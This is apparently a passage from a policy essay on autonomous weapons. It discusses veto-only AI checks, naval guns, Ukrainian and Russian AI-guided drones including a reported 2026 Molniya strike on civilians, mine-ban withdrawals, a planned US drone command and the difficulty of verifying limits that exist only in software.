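The same general abilities could still save lives, since a model that can interpret scenes might detect the sheet a surrendering crew has hung from their tank's hatch. Designers could get some of this benefit by letting the model stop attacks but never start them, much as Arkin's governor does. A narrow program would choose targets within its fixed limits, and the general model would check each one and could veto the attack. If the model missed something, the weapon would be no more dangerous than without the veto. A mistaken veto could do some harm, because a munition that passed over a real target would keep searching and might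 hit something else. On a ship's gun, a mistaken veto could let an incoming missile through.

The greater risk is that commanders would come to trust the veto and send the weapon into towns they would otherwise avoid. Reviewers could guard against this by approving a weapon only for places where it would be acceptable without the veto.

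## Do the limits hold in war?

A rule that confines a weapon to certain targets and places protects civilians only if armies obey it even when doing so could lose them a battle. Navies have kept their automatic guns to much the same task for over forty years. In Ukraine, both sides are now trying out drones that choose their own targets on land.

### Forty years of ships' guns

Most autonomous weapons in service are still fairly tightly limited, according to the ICRC. Many stay in one place, and some armies put up barriers to keep civilians away. Armed forces chose many of these limits themselves, partly to comply with the law. In the Phalanx accidents during exercises, crews neglected their procedures, but no navy had started to use the gun against new targets.

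This shows that limits can last, but navies have had little reason to loosen these ones. An automatic gun that fires too readily endangers the navy's own aircraft, so its crew has a practical reason, as well as a legal one, to want tight settings. When the US Navy did widen the gun's targets to include boats and helicopters, it also gave people a larger part in the decision to fire, because operators can first identify these targets by eye.

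Nothing similar restrained the use of mines. The ICRC notes that armies used them with far fewer restrictions than the other weapons it counts as autonomous. An extra mine costs an army very little, and the people who step on mines years later are usually civilians.

### Drones that lose their link

The ICRC warns that armies are loosening these limits. It also points to the spread of AI in targeting and the development of offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. The war in Ukraine provides more specific evidence.

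Russian jamming often cuts the link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment says the country increasingly uses drones that can complete an attack after losing the link. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) also describes growing use of AI-guided drones, and discusses why jamming may become less effective and whether decoys can fool these drones.

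A drone that finishes an attack without a link is not necessarily autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that both armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. If the link fails, the operator cannot call the drone back but has already judged that particular target.

Public claims often blur this difference. In July 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that Ukraine's AI-guided drones had cut the average survival time of Russian recruits on the battlefield to between 20 and 30 minutes (Dubovyk, 2026, *CIA Director*). "AI-guided" could mean that the drone chose its target, or only that it followed one a pilot had picked. Army units, officials and manufacturers have reasons to make drones sound capable, so drone wreckage is better evidence than their statements.

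### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Its operators had sent it to the station, and it chose its own target in the last part of the flight, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to steer around a building and never reached them. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

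There is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that hit the city was not encrypted. Experts could therefore see the terrain images that kept it on course and the code that indicated which kinds of target it would attack.

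However, this account comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The number of these drones Russia uses is also unclear. Three days before the strike, a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" said that Russia was using them on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*), but Ukraine told the Times only that Russia had been testing them there since May.

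Governments could even dispute whether this drone was an autonomous weapon. On the Geneva chair's reading, a weapon does not choose its target if it attacks a specific group that people picked out, and Russia could argue that the propane tanks at one petrol station are such a group. The answer might depend on what the drone would have done if it had strayed off course and detected other propane tanks.

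Whatever the drone is called, it broke nearly every limit governments have proposed for such weapons. A petrol station is not a military objective by nature, this one was in a city, and the drone had no antenna, so nobody could stop the attack. The three victims would have been safe only if Russia had kept such drones away from places where civilians gather. A more accurate target profile would not have saved them, because the drone did not mistake them for a target.

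There is less evidence that autonomous weapons have hunted people. United Nations experts on Libya wrote in a 2021 report, cited by the ICRC, that drones had pursued retreating fighters there. They named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as a weapon that could attack without a data link, but they did not show that one had chosen a target by itself or report that one had killed anybody. In Crimea, Ukraine is testing systems that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. By late August 2026 there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

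### Withdrawals from the mine ban

The ban on anti-personnel mines has also weakened near Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

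The five states said that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish defence research report on Finland's decision, attributes it mainly to what the war had taught the Finns about Russian tactics, but also to political changes in Finland and the United States. Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that Finland now plans to build a million mines.

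A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal from the treaty, and Ukraine has instead tried to "suspend" it. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls the attempted suspension unlawful. UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently deployed by drones.

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 84 percent of them were civilians. The five withdrawals cannot explain this total, since the first took effect only in the last week of the year.

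The treaty has still achieved a great deal. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 162 members remain and that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines between them. For years, even the main countries that refused to join largely avoided using mines.

The withdrawals suggest that strict rules on autonomous weapons, like lenient ones, could fail. After keeping a complete ban on mines for years, the five states decided they needed the weapon and left the treaty rather than exploit an exception. But they had to give six months' notice, and a country that has destroyed its mines has to make or buy new ones before it can lay any. Other governments therefore had time to object.

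### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces to use far more drones. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

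A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The memo adds that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

None of this changes the rules on human judgement. Despite its name, the command would be responsible for unmanned systems in general, many of which have a pilot who picks each target. Its approved mission is to build them quickly and cheaply and to keep adapting them. That will probably put pressure on the Pentagon's reviews, because a drone that changes every few weeks no longer matches the one officials approved. But a single headquarters could apply one standard where separate programmes might each have applied their own.

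### Why outsiders cannot see a software limit

An inspector can count mines and visit the factory that makes them, but a limit that exists only in software is much harder to check. Suppose two drones have the same camera, computer and warhead, but one may attack only a truck that its pilot has marked, while the other may attack any truck it finds. They look identical, and an army could turn the first into the second overnight by loading a new file, then reverse the change before an inspector arrived.

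Inspectors would learn more by reading the program, but few states would show it to a rival, because the rival could use it to work out how to deceive the weapon. Inspectors would also have to verify that the weapon runs the program they read. If the target profile is inside a neural network, they could not tell from the program which objects the profile covers.

In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine the drone's targets only because its computer was not encrypted. The main attraction of building limits into hardware is that investigators can still check them when the code is encrypted, as they could have checked that the drone had no antenna. A small battery restricts how long a drone can search, and a metal stop can prevent a gun from turning towards a harbour. If a weapon's only sensor is a receiver for radar signals, no software update can make it recognise a person on foot. The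 ICRC warns that an enemy may hack an autonomous weapon or feed it false signals, so hardware limits also help an army that wants to keep its own rules. But no hardware limit can distinguish an army's truck from a family's, and an army with a workshop can fit a bigger battery or add a camera.

Another remedy is to keep records, which the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require. A munition usually destroys its own records when it explodes, and a jammed one cannot transmit them. The army could instead save a copy of the program and settings before each launch. To show later that it had not altered the copy, it could give the file's checksum to a neutral organisation in advance. The checksum would not reveal the program, but after a suspicious strike investigators could reject any file that did not match it. They would still have to take the army's word that the weapon had been running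 that file, and the army could refuse to produce it.

The Pentagon's directive also requires a new senior review after substantial changes. This rule is sensible for a gun that changes once in ten years, but if developers update a drone every two weeks and a review takes two months, four more updates will be waiting by the time officials approve the first. Reviewers could use automated tests for small repairs and save the full review for changes to targets, areas or required confidence. But a seemingly small change, such as retraining a network to recognise one new vehicle, can alter how the network classifies others.

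### Whether an exemption strengthens the rule

Governments disagree about whether narrow rules lead to stronger ones. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard writes that some policymakers fear a modest agreement would rule out a better one later, while others see it as a step in a longer process. He thinks there are many options between a binding treaty and nothing, although the choice is usually presented as one or the other.

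A narrow exemption would probably make a general rule easier to accept. Few naval powers would sign a treaty that banned the guns their crews rely on against missiles. The Mine Ban Treaty similarly exempted anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier detonates, and most countries joined it.

The recent loosening also did not come through exemptions, and a treaty without any would not have prevented it. Russia has not accepted any special rule on autonomous weapons, so it needed no exception before it sent its drones to Zaporizhzhia. The five European states wanted the weapon that their treaty banned.

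Exemptions can grow, however, as the Pentagon's exceptions to senior review did in 2023. The department writes these exceptions itself, so it did not need any other government's consent to widen them.

An exemption worded to cover "narrow systems" in general would be much easier to abuse than one for ships' guns that shoot at missiles on the open sea, which a navy would gain little by stretching. The Molniya drone apparently had one task, a stored route and a short list of targets, so Russia could have called it a narrow system. To exclude the drone, the exemption would have to specify where armies may use a weapon and what may be nearby, as well as how the weapon works.

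States could also list the exempt uses in a treaty and add to the list only by agreement, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. An army could still break the rule, but it could not widen the exemption on its own and claim to be following the rule. But a government that urgently wanted a new exemption might leave the treaty instead of waiting, as Finland left the mine ban treaty.

Governments would find it easier to agree on such a list before many armies depend on weapons that it leaves out. The ICRC notes that some of the most effective bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had widely used the weapon. Russia and Ukraine are already testing drones that choose their own targets, so governments may not have much time left to act before such weapons are widely used.
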